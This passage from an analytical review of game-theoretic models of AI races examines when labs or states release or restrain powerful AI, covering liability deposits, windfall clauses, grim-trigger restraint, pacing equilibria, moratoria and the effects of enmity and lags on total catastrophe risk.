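In the two-lab example, the hazard also cancels out of lab A's decision, but only if lab B is going to release anyway. In that case, A does better to release too, whatever the hazard. If B holds, A does better to release at a hazard of 2% and to hold at 10%.

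Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither state releases. In that case both get 0, which is better than losing 10 or 20. A state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt. Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost of war. The same formula gives the threshold at which the leader breaks even in a winner-takes-all AI race. Rivals who expected each other to wait would be deterred from releasing AGI just as nuclear powers are deterred from striking.

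Tan replies that the race has already begun, so each side should assume the other will accelerate. Tan therefore sets aside a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon as a description of the situation before a race starts. The study found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. But Tan's argument assumes that rivals must expect each other to release, which is the point in dispute.

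There is a better defence, although Tan doesn't work it out. Suppose both states know that the value of AGI will keep rising until it passes 37.5. From then on a release is profitable, so each expects the other to release at some point. Just before the value reaches 37.5, a state would lose far less by releasing first than by coming second, so it should release slightly earlier. The rival can foresee this and release earlier still, and the reasoning continues back to a value of 12.5. The same backward reasoning undermines restraint in a repeated game with a known last round.

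This defence works only if both states are confident that the profitable moment will come and that the other will seize it. The first release must also settle the outcome, so that nobody can reward a rival for holding back or punish it for releasing. Where rivals can keep reacting to each other, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats a forced race as only one of four possible outcomes, depending on the risk and on how far apart the rivals are. The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same however many players release, which Tan assumes.

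Tan also claims that the follower gains almost nothing by waiting, since it can't escape a catastrophe that the leader causes. That is right for a permanent loss of control, but when accidents are smaller, a firm can wait and learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, to benefit from others' experiments. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

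#### Believing that one's own system is safer

The size of the catastrophe matters again if each state thinks it is the more careful one. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

where π₁ is the state's estimate of its own chance of building a safe system and π₂ is its estimate of the rival's. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and a catastrophe costs 100, the premium is 10. That is enough to cover the whole cost of releasing, so the state would rather lead than follow however little AGI was worth. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it wants to release.

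Such a state may be right, because going first does reduce the danger if its rival is more careless and about to release. But both sides can believe this about each other, and at least one of them is wrong. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by several heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to the AI of OpenAI and Google.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It would persuade both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that belief has no effect in the basic model and speeds up the race when each side trusts only itself. Tan concludes that an accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. This is too strong, because it again assumes that the rival will release. In the two-lab example, an accident that raised the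 labs' estimate of the hazard from 2% to 10% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The labs could then hold back without any new law, provided that each trusted the other to do so.

### Charging the leader and sharing the prize

If the catastrophe cancels because both sides bear it alike, a penalty that falls only on the leader will not cancel. Tan therefore proposes that a regulator make whoever releases an unsafe system privately liable for an amount P. In a winner-takes-all race, the threshold at which leading beats following rises from I/π to

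(I + (1 − π)P)/π.

This equals the planner's threshold when P = 2D, so the liability has to be twice what the catastrophe costs each state. In the numerical example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. The leader would still expect to lose 20 at that threshold, as much as it would lose by following. The liability therefore delays the release until the two states together break even, but it doesn't stop the leader from releasing at a loss.

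One objection to penalizing developers for a permanent loss of control is that there may be no court left to impose the penalty and nobody to collect it. Even if there were, a fine would mean nothing to a developer that had already lost everything. The remedy therefore has to work before control is lost.

Tan accepts this and proposes a penalty that applies at release. A developer would have to put up capital beforehand, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, a security whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. It would forfeit the capital if it released a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan adds that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure of its system would be survivable. Survivable and unsurvivable disasters come from the same misalignment, so discouraging uncertified releases should make both less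 likely.

This answers the objection about timing, but Tan's equation doesn't match the written proposal. Under the equation, the developer loses its deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned, whereas under the written proposal it loses the deposit for any uncertified release. The written proposal is better and requires a much smaller deposit. If the developer is certain to lose its deposit, the deposit needs to equal only the expected harm to both states, 2(1 − π)D, which is 40 instead of 200 in the example. The proposal then depends on whether the inspector who certifies systems can tell a safe one from an unsafe one.

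Tan concedes that no company or government could post a deposit of twice D when D stands for human extinction, and treats the rule mainly as a reason to demand as large a deposit as is feasible. Partial liability does help. Under Tan's equation, a liability of 50 instead of 200 would still double the threshold from 12.5 to 25. But a developer that expects to dominate the world may consider any feasible deposit worth posting.

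It is also unclear who would hold the deposit. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that Tan's remedy needs an authority able to coerce the racers, and no such authority exists above states. It instead proposes a voluntary scheme that would use surplus from the race to fund faster safety research. The objection is much weaker within one country, where a national regulator could impose Tan's deposit on companies.

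Tan's second remedy makes coming second less terrible. If the follower receives a share S of the value of AGI, the threshold reaches the planner's level when

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, the share that must be promised to the rival is 40%, and it rises toward one half as the catastrophe becomes more severe. At exactly one half, nobody gains by being first. Even 40% is a very large share for a state to promise its main rival.

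A company might find it easier to promise part of its profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise, called a windfall clause, to the model in *Racing to the precipice*. The winner gives away a fixed part of any enormous profits from AI. The losers mind a rival's victory less if much of the money goes to causes they value, so the clause works like a reduction in enmity.

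When two firms have an enmity of 1, µ is 2 and capabilities are public, the risk of disaster without a clause is 41.7% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.29. At this enmity, each firm considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If they consider money given to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster and both pledge half the prize, the risk falls to 28% and the expected payoff rises to 0.40. If both pledge all of it, the risk disappears and the payoff rises to 0.60, so a full pledge is in both firms' self-interest. If they instead considered the donations 80% as bad as a disaster, a full pledge would leave each firm with 0.20, less than the 0.29 it would expect without a clause.

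Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed, to stop firms from leaving others to make the promise. Collecting the money is harder. They acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, so its rivals would have to trust the promise before they had any means of enforcing it.

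## The view that shared danger can make restraint self-enforcing

Liability rules and windfall clauses need someone who can still enforce them after a developer has built a very powerful system. Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without an enforcer. If a lab expects its release to prompt further releases by its rival, and those releases might end in a loss of control for both, it may hold back purely out of self-interest. In that case, a greater danger makes restraint easier. In Tan's model, by contrast, the size of the danger doesn't affect which side wants to move first.

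### Why a higher risk can help

In the two-lab example, suppose both labs plan to hold until somebody releases and to release in every round after that. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. While both labs hold, each can expect a total of 10. A lab that breaks ranks gets 1.5 straight away, and then both labs release for as long as they keep control. With x = 0.9 × (1 − p) as the effective weight on the next round, its expected total is

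1.5 + x + x² + … = 1.5 + x/(1 − x).

At a hazard of 2%, this comes to 8.97, so neither lab wants to abandon restraint. At 0.5%, it comes to 10.07, and both labs want to. The grim trigger supports restraint only when the hazard is above about 0.58%.

Most of the deterrent comes from the rival's response. At a hazard of 2%, a lab that releases while its rival holds back gains 0.5 immediately, loses 0.18 through the risk of its own release, and loses another 1.35 through the releases that follow. If the rival did not respond, holding back would be worthwhile only above a hazard of 5.6%, almost ten times the threshold when it does.

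Releasing in response punishes the other lab only because release is dangerous. If the hazard is zero, two labs that release in every round each earn 1 per round, the same as they earn by holding, so the threat deters neither of them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do destabilising new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once Root adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

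The threat deters labs more when they are patient, because a lab that abandons restraint gains in one round but faces danger in all later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the labs could sustain restraint at any hazard above about 0.005%.

A grim trigger is dangerous to rely on, because one mistaken release would commit both labs to releasing until they lost control. But a temporary punishment can also deter a release. At a hazard of 2%, three rounds of mutual release followed by a return to holding are enough, because a lab that releases first can then expect a payoff of only 9.90. The total risk of losing control over the original release and the three punishment rounds is 7.8%.

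The threat of punishment is also weak because, once a lab has released and the world has survived, both labs would be better off skipping the punishment. A shorter punishment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At a hazard of 2%, returning to holding immediately is worth 10 to each lab, compared with 9.52 if they first go through three rounds of punishment and 8.47 if they release forever. If the labs can talk to each other, they may well agree to forgive, and a lab that expects forgiveness has little reason to hold in the first place. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that neither lab gain by abandoning the punishment alone.

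Danger can make restraint possible in this example but never guarantees it, because both labs releasing forever remains an equilibrium at any hazard.

### Pacing when progress is valuable

The two-lab example offers no reward for progress, so the labs lose nothing by holding forever. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* appeared in September 2026, amid calls from heads of AI companies to pace development. In it, they ask when profit-maximising firms would pace themselves even though progress makes them richer.

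In this model, a racing firm advances at speed 1 and the safety threshold rises at speed g. The parameter α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. As the frontier moves further above the threshold, the hazard may keep rising, but never at an increasing rate. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be greater than α − β for racing to have a finite value even if no disaster occurs.

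The simplest case has two equal firms exactly at the threshold and a constant hazard λ above it. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Measured against the starting rate of profit, the two options are worth

Pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

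Racing is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth in profit that racing brings. A lone developer uses the same rule to decide when to stop.

Below this cutoff, racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from the threshold can't fall behind, because its rival has the same maximum speed. It earns at least the racing payoff whatever the rival does, so it would not accept a lower payoff from pacing.

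Above the cutoff, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one until the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. This higher cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm that is ahead of a rival who always races. If the leader paces, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. Once the hazard is larger than that loss, the leader prefers to pace even though the rival still races.

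The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because a firm that slows down loses less business to its rival if the rival slows down too, which partly offsets the loss from slowing down. If rivals did each other no commercial harm, β would be zero and the range with two equilibria would disappear.

As an example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). The unit of time is arbitrary, so these rates need not be as high as they look. If the unit is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year, profits grow by 10% a year when both race and 5% a year when both pace, and a hazard of 0.9 is 9% a year.

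| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 26% | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 59% | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 70% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, despite a one-in-four chance of disaster within ten years. They therefore have no coordination problem and would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the people who need protection are those outside the game.

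At 0.9, the firms face a coordination problem, since both would be better off pacing but neither can bring that about alone. At 1.2, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

### What a leader does

The pacing equilibrium must also specify what each firm does when one is ahead. The follower races until it catches up. The leader races while the frontier is below the safety threshold. At or above the threshold, the leader compares racing forever with letting the follower catch up. To let the follower catch up, the leader paces if the frontier is at the threshold and pauses if the frontier is above it.

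Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or one year of racing if the unit of time is ten years. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its current profit. If the leader paces and the follower starts pacing too after catching up, the leader gets 0.370. If the follower instead keeps racing after catching up and the leader then resumes racing, the leader gets 0.340. Whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects to happen after it loses its lead.

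A leader with a large advantage is harder to stop from racing. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader ahead by more than about 0.29, or roughly three years of racing, races forever because the benefits of joint pacing are too distant to matter. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader at the threshold paces no matter how large its lead is.

With a constant hazard, if letting the follower catch up is worthwhile, the leader does best to start doing so immediately. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, the leader may first race further above the threshold and then pause, because the first steps add little danger and racing preserves the lead for longer. Fudenberg and Koh find this behaviour even at a risk just above the upper cutoff, so pacing in equilibrium doesn't always mean slowing down as soon as danger appears.

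Two equal firms that start well above the threshold may not slow down at all, because they would give up growth and remain in danger while they waited for safety research to catch up. At a hazard of 0.9, they race forever if they are more than about 0.062 above the threshold. If the unit of time is ten years, they reach that point after racing for about 15 months past the threshold. At a hazard of 1.2, it takes about 22 months. Shared danger therefore supports restraint much better before the frontier has gone far beyond what safety research can handle than afterwards.

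### Patience and faster safety research

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth by staying within the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the hazard cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3, which it was not before, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

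Fudenberg and Koh prove that better safety research does not strengthen firms' incentive to race, assuming that the hazard never rises at an increasing rate as the frontier moves further past the threshold. Better research makes the frontier outrun the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous when the hazard rises with the distance between them. But the lost growth advantage matters at least as much for the firms' incentives. Without the assumption about the hazard, the result need not hold.

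The cutoffs extend to rising hazards through an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Patience affects the cutoffs only through this number. A more patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards late in a race, so its effective hazard is higher and it is more inclined to pace. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs, just as it didn't affect the lone developer's stopping rule.

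Safety research cannot always eliminate the bad equilibrium. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1, so any hazard, however small, rules out racing once g is close enough to 1. But if the hazard rises from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms that race only slightly faster than safety improves face very little danger for a long time. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

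### Threats that depend on past behaviour

So far the firms have responded only to current capabilities and safety. If they can also reward and punish each other for past behaviour, the lower cutoff for permanent pacing stays where it was, whereas in the two-lab example restraint becomes possible at lower risks. Fudenberg and Koh show that, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing from the threshold is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing. A grim trigger can support this outcome.

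This result also applies to a broader class of profit functions, under which how pacing compares with racing may change as capabilities grow. For permanent pacing to be an equilibrium, pacing must then be at least as good as racing at every future level of capability. If everyone knows that racing will become clearly more profitable at some point, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, even if it is better for both firms today.

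At low risks, the firms may have no alternative to racing. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold leads to permanent racing. The exact condition on impatience is

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

In the worked example, the right side is 5. With a hazard of 0.3 and r = 3, the left side is only 3.3, so the theorem doesn't apply. Permanent pacing is still impossible, but some partial restraint might be possible. If r were 5 instead, the firms could only race.

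Firms can also cooperate in ways that harm everyone else. When r + λ is less than α and the hazard is between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits. Even allowing for the risk of disaster, each firm's discounted profit grows fast enough during its own turn to make the wait worthwhile. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, and they support the arrangement with the threat of permanent racing. The worked example doesn't meet the first condition because r is greater than α, but the result shows that the threats that enforce restraint can also enforce an agreement to take risks.

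High risks make permanent racing harder to sustain. Suppose two equal firms are racing and one of them pauses. If its rival would keep racing regardless, the pause would not reduce the hazard, which the rival would determine, and the firm that paused would fall behind. Racing from a tie is therefore a Nash equilibrium at any hazard. But above the upper cutoff, the rival's threat to keep racing is not credible. Once ahead, the rival would do better to slow down and let safety catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. This caution also benefits the firm that paused.

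Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm must receive from a tie at the threshold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. They then repeat the argument, starting from each new minimum. If the resulting minimum exceeds the racing payoff, firms that start from such a tie can't race forever in any equilibrium. The minimum also limits the probability of disaster by any given date, because too high a probability would push the firms' payoffs below it.

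The calculation requires r > α and g > 1/2, so it doesn't cover the worked example, where g = 1/2. Even with faster safety research, a constant hazard of 1.2 would make the minimum no higher than the racing payoff, so it would give no useful ceiling. The method works better when the hazard starts at zero and rises very steeply, because a leader just above the threshold can then wait for safety at little risk. I would therefore rely more on the cutoffs than on this ceiling.

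### A moratorium between states

Threats may be less effective in a race between states, because the first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at almost everything, might win permanently. Shared danger can still make restraint self-enforcing if it is large compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual assumptions behind racing lead to this conclusion. If ASI would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then a race risks a war between great powers as well as a loss of control. They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

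A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out the simplest version. Two equal rivals either build ASI or don't. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a safe rival is worth −W, doom costs both D, and the outcome is worth 0 if nobody builds. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the probability of doom. This is negative when

q > 1/(1 + D/W).

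If doom is as bad as winning is good, the danger must exceed 50% before a side would refrain. If doom is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Below the cutoff the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. How bad it would be to lose affects how much trust each side needs but not the cutoff, because a side whose rival is refraining doesn't risk losing.

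*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds luck and a trade-off between speed and safety. Each of two states chooses either to race or to impose a moratorium, which the model treats as complete safety. If a state that races wins, it loses control of its system with a probability of 15%. The stronger state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy follows a logistic curve,

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how little a lead matters. Two equal states each win half the time. At σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equal rival under a moratorium wins 82% of the time.

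A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a loss of control costs each state C. Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, so a value of 1 means that the winner takes everything. For equal states, the model's formulas give these limits on C:

| | Mutual moratorium is stable from | Mutual racing is stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
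| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In the first row, a moratorium becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing also remains stable until losing control is almost nine times as bad. Beyond that, each state prefers a moratorium whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both limits. So does more luck, because racing then raises a state's chance of winning by less. In the paper's equations, σ measures luck in the race, since one of the states always wins, though the paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible.

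The word "moratorium" is also misleading, because the option it describes is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A state that imposes a moratorium can still win, and would do so safely. If both states impose one, each has an even chance of gaining supremacy without any danger.

Suppose instead that a state under a moratorium could not build ASI, and that if neither state built it, each would get 0.5, halfway between winning and losing everything. A state that raced alone would be certain to win the race, but with a 15% risk of losing control. A mutual moratorium would be stable only if C were at least 2.33, instead of 1.59. Mutual racing would be stable however bad a loss of control would be, because a state that stopped alone would face the same 15% risk with no chance of winning. The result that a severe enough danger makes both states stop therefore depends on their being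 able to compete after stopping.

The states also choose only once, as the paper acknowledges. They can't punish a rival for racing, so the model leaves out the threats that lowered the required hazard from 5.6% to 0.58% in the two-lab example. But it also leaves out the danger that a moratorium becomes less stable over time. The paper suggests that in a repeated version, pausing would be rational until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of pre-empting the rival. A state that could foresee that moment might want to act just before it.

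### If racing remains an equilibrium

One objection is that most of these results show only that restraint is possible. The same is true of the model of a pause agreement between two countries in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In its main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. Even after both countries have accepted the agreement and paid for monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that waits while its rival advances gets only 0.6.

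The objection is correct, but it doesn't establish how much trust restraint requires. Suppose a lab in the two-lab example believes that its rival will either follow the grim trigger or release in every round. If the lab holds in the first round and the rival releases, the lab loses 0.5 in that round and can release from then on. If the rival holds too, the lab gains the difference between 10 and the payoff for breaking ranks. The lab should therefore hold if the chance that its rival follows the grim trigger is at least the value in the last column.

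| Hazard | Payoff for breaking ranks | Chance needed to justify holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.67 | 61% |
| 2% | 8.97 | 33% |
| 5% | 7.40 | 16% |
| 10% | 5.76 | 11% |

At a hazard of 10%, a lab should still try holding even if it expects an 80% chance that its rival will release. When the labs consider only a single round, with holding assured afterwards, a lab facing the same hazard should hold only if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to hold than to release. Repetition lowers the confidence a lab needs in its rival because the lab can hold for one round and change course if the rival releases.

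The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where losing ground has lasting effects. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 gains 0.025 by slowing down if the rival later paces and loses 0.005 if the rival doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace after catching up.

Promises alone are weak evidence of what a rival will do. Any lab benefits when its rival holds, so a lab that plans to release has as much reason to promise restraint as one that plans to hold. Holding for a round is better evidence, because a lab that holds loses out if its rival releases.

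These calculations assume that a lab can bear the loss from a failed test. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy, and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. In the two-lab example, the grim trigger can deter a lab only if the immediate gain from releasing alone is less than 1.53 at a hazard of 2%, or 4.74 at a hazard of 10%. The original gain of 0.5 is well below both limits, but the gain from a release that brought lasting dominance would exceed them.

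If one release could settle the contest, punishment would come too late, so labs would hold back only if the danger outweighed the prize from the start. If progress comes in smaller steps, a lab can still respond after its rival takes one, provided it finds out quickly enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, perpetual racing can sustain itself.

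## The view that the outcome depends on who is behind and how hostile the rivals are

Most of the calculations so far have assumed equal rivals. In practice, one rival is usually ahead, and some rivals would mind losing to each other much more than others would. Both the gap and the hostility affect how much a player has to lose, and therefore how much risk it will accept.

In the two-lab example, suppose that lab A has a lasting lead worth 0.5 a round, at lab B's expense. When both labs make the same choice, A gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5. A lab that releases alone still takes a further 0.5 from the other. If both labs will hold in every later round, B's future is worth 4.5 instead of 9, so B will hold alongside A only when the hazard is above 11.1%, twice the cutoff for equal labs. A has more to lose, so its cutoff falls to 3.7%.

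Now suppose that the labs are also hostile, and that each subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own. These are the hazards above which each lab would hold if its rival did:

| | No hostility | Hostile labs |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal labs | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Leader | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Laggard | 11.1% | 55.6% |

Restraint requires both labs to hold back, so it fails whenever the hazard is below the laggard's cutoff. The hostile laggard, B, tolerates a high hazard because it has little to lose. It subtracts a quarter of A's payoff of 1.5 from its own 0.5, which leaves only 0.125. If it subtracted a third instead, nothing would be left, and no hazard would deter it.

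Unlike this example, the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets the lab that is behind catch up and lets labs choose how boldly to release.

### A race between states that are still learning

In each period of that model, two states choose to wait or to "implement" a version of the technology. Implementing means building a version and trying to use it against the rival, so it covers both development and release.

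Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. Both states can see both levels, an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues relax. A state can implement any version up to its own level. More capable versions are more likely to bring victory, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is the most likely to cause a disaster.

In the main numerical example, a version of capability 1 has no effect half the time, and one of capability 2 has no effect 5% of the time. A state that stays one step below the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. A state that goes to the limit runs a higher risk, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe vary to see how behaviour changes. If both states implement, the one with the more capable version acts first, and the other acts only if the first version has no effect. If the race is still open at the end of a period, each state has a 25% chance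 of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 in a disaster. Because e lies between 0 and 1, each state prefers defeat to disaster.

Suppose both states have reached level 2. If they wait for one of them to master the technology, each has an even chance of losing, which is worth −e/2. A state that tries the weaker version now causes a disaster 5% of the time, wins 45% of the time, and is otherwise back where it started. That is worth

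−0.05 − 0.5 × e/2,

which beats waiting when e is above 0.2. Below that level of enmity both states can wait until the technology is safe, provided the stronger version is too dangerous to tempt them. At an enmity of 0.3, each has a reason to try early.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider only Markov strategies, so neither state can reward or punish past behaviour. Where the model has several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk, so rivals who coordinate badly could face a higher risk than the one reported.

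### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Suppose one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and their enmity is 0.3. Both go to the limit at every stage if doing so carries a risk below about 17%. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses its weaker version, but both go to the limit if the laggard draws level. Above about 20%, both wait while one is behind, and use the weaker version once they are level.

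At an enmity of 0.6, the states are willing to go to the limit at much higher risks. Solving the model with these settings gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

| Risk of one attempt at the limit | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 22% | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 32.1% |
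| 36% | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Suppose safety researchers cut the risk of an attempt at the limit from 22% to 16%. At an enmity of 0.3, the total risk rises from 3.7% to 17.1%, because the states now use a version that they had avoided. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people or states respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Both states also end up worse off, with the leader's expected payoff falling from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41.

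At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement lowers the total risk from 23.5% to 17.1%. These states were already going to the limit, so the improvement can't tempt them to go further. Safety research is therefore more likely to help directly when the rivals are very hostile, though they also start from a higher risk. Lower enmity never increases the total risk in the model.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that better safety research doesn't strengthen the incentive to race. But research in their model makes the careful option more profitable, while research in the example above improves only the reckless option.

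*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. For example, if enmity is 0.3 and the stronger version carries an 18% risk, cutting the weaker version's risk from 5% to 2% lowers the total risk from 9.4% to 3.2%. But making the weaker version safer can also increase the total risk. If it carried an 8% risk and the stronger version 22%, both states would wait for mastery and there would be no disaster. Cutting the 8% to 5% would raise the total risk from zero to 3.7%.

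Another suggestion is to keep some safety results private until the results are good enough to make powerful systems much safer. This would avoid the cases in the middle of the table, where a partial improvement does harm. The suggestion is hard to follow because a researcher would have to know which side of a cutoff the rivals were on. If the rivals were already using the dangerous version, the delay would only prolong the danger.

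### When a laggard is more dangerous than an equal

In the model, a state that has fallen behind can be more reckless than one in a close race, because it can compete only by using technology that it barely understands. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely.

The paper illustrates this with a slower race, in which each state has only a 1% chance of moving up a level per period. An attempt at the limit causes a disaster 11% of the time, and a more careful attempt 1% of the time. Suppose a version of capability 1 produces a victory or a disaster in 14% of attempts. The model then gives these total risks:

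| Enmity | One state is behind | Both states are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard keeps making attempts that have an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory. It does so because it would otherwise almost certainly lose, which it considers nearly as bad as a disaster. In this example, the laggard starts taking such risks when enmity reaches about 0.79.

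Even a hostile laggard waits unless it has a real chance of winning. If an attempt with the weaker version had an effect only 12% of the time, the laggard would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the total risk would be 7.8% instead of 41%. A drop of two percentage points in capability changes the result this much because the example lies close to a cutoff. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern also holds with more than two states and when a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it.

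Weakening a rival is therefore an unreliable way to make a race safer. In the example, pushing an evenly matched but hostile rival down to level 1 would raise the total risk from about 7% to 41%. Weakening it further could lower the risk again. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe caution against treating this as a general argument for helping either side, and suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from using a particular technology may work better.

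In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, it is the leader who needs restraining. The follower can race without adding to the danger, because the hazard depends only on the frontier and safety knowledge protects both firms equally. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state's safety depends on what it has learned for itself. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about safety knowledge is closer to the truth if a laggard can copy the leader's safety methods along with its technology. A laggard that copies the technology without the understanding needed to handle it is a danger in its own right.

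### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when such a bargain would hold without an outside enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons.

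In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has a small chance of bringing transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and imposes a continuing loss on the loser. The accidents are survivable and can recur, so this model doesn't include a permanent loss of control.

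Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the agreement, they go back to racing. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

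In one worked example, a state that funds research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of bringing transformative AI, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. The winner then receives a payoff of 1 per period, and the loser receives −4.

The bargain works in this example only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. With other values, the bargain can work for a wider range of gaps.

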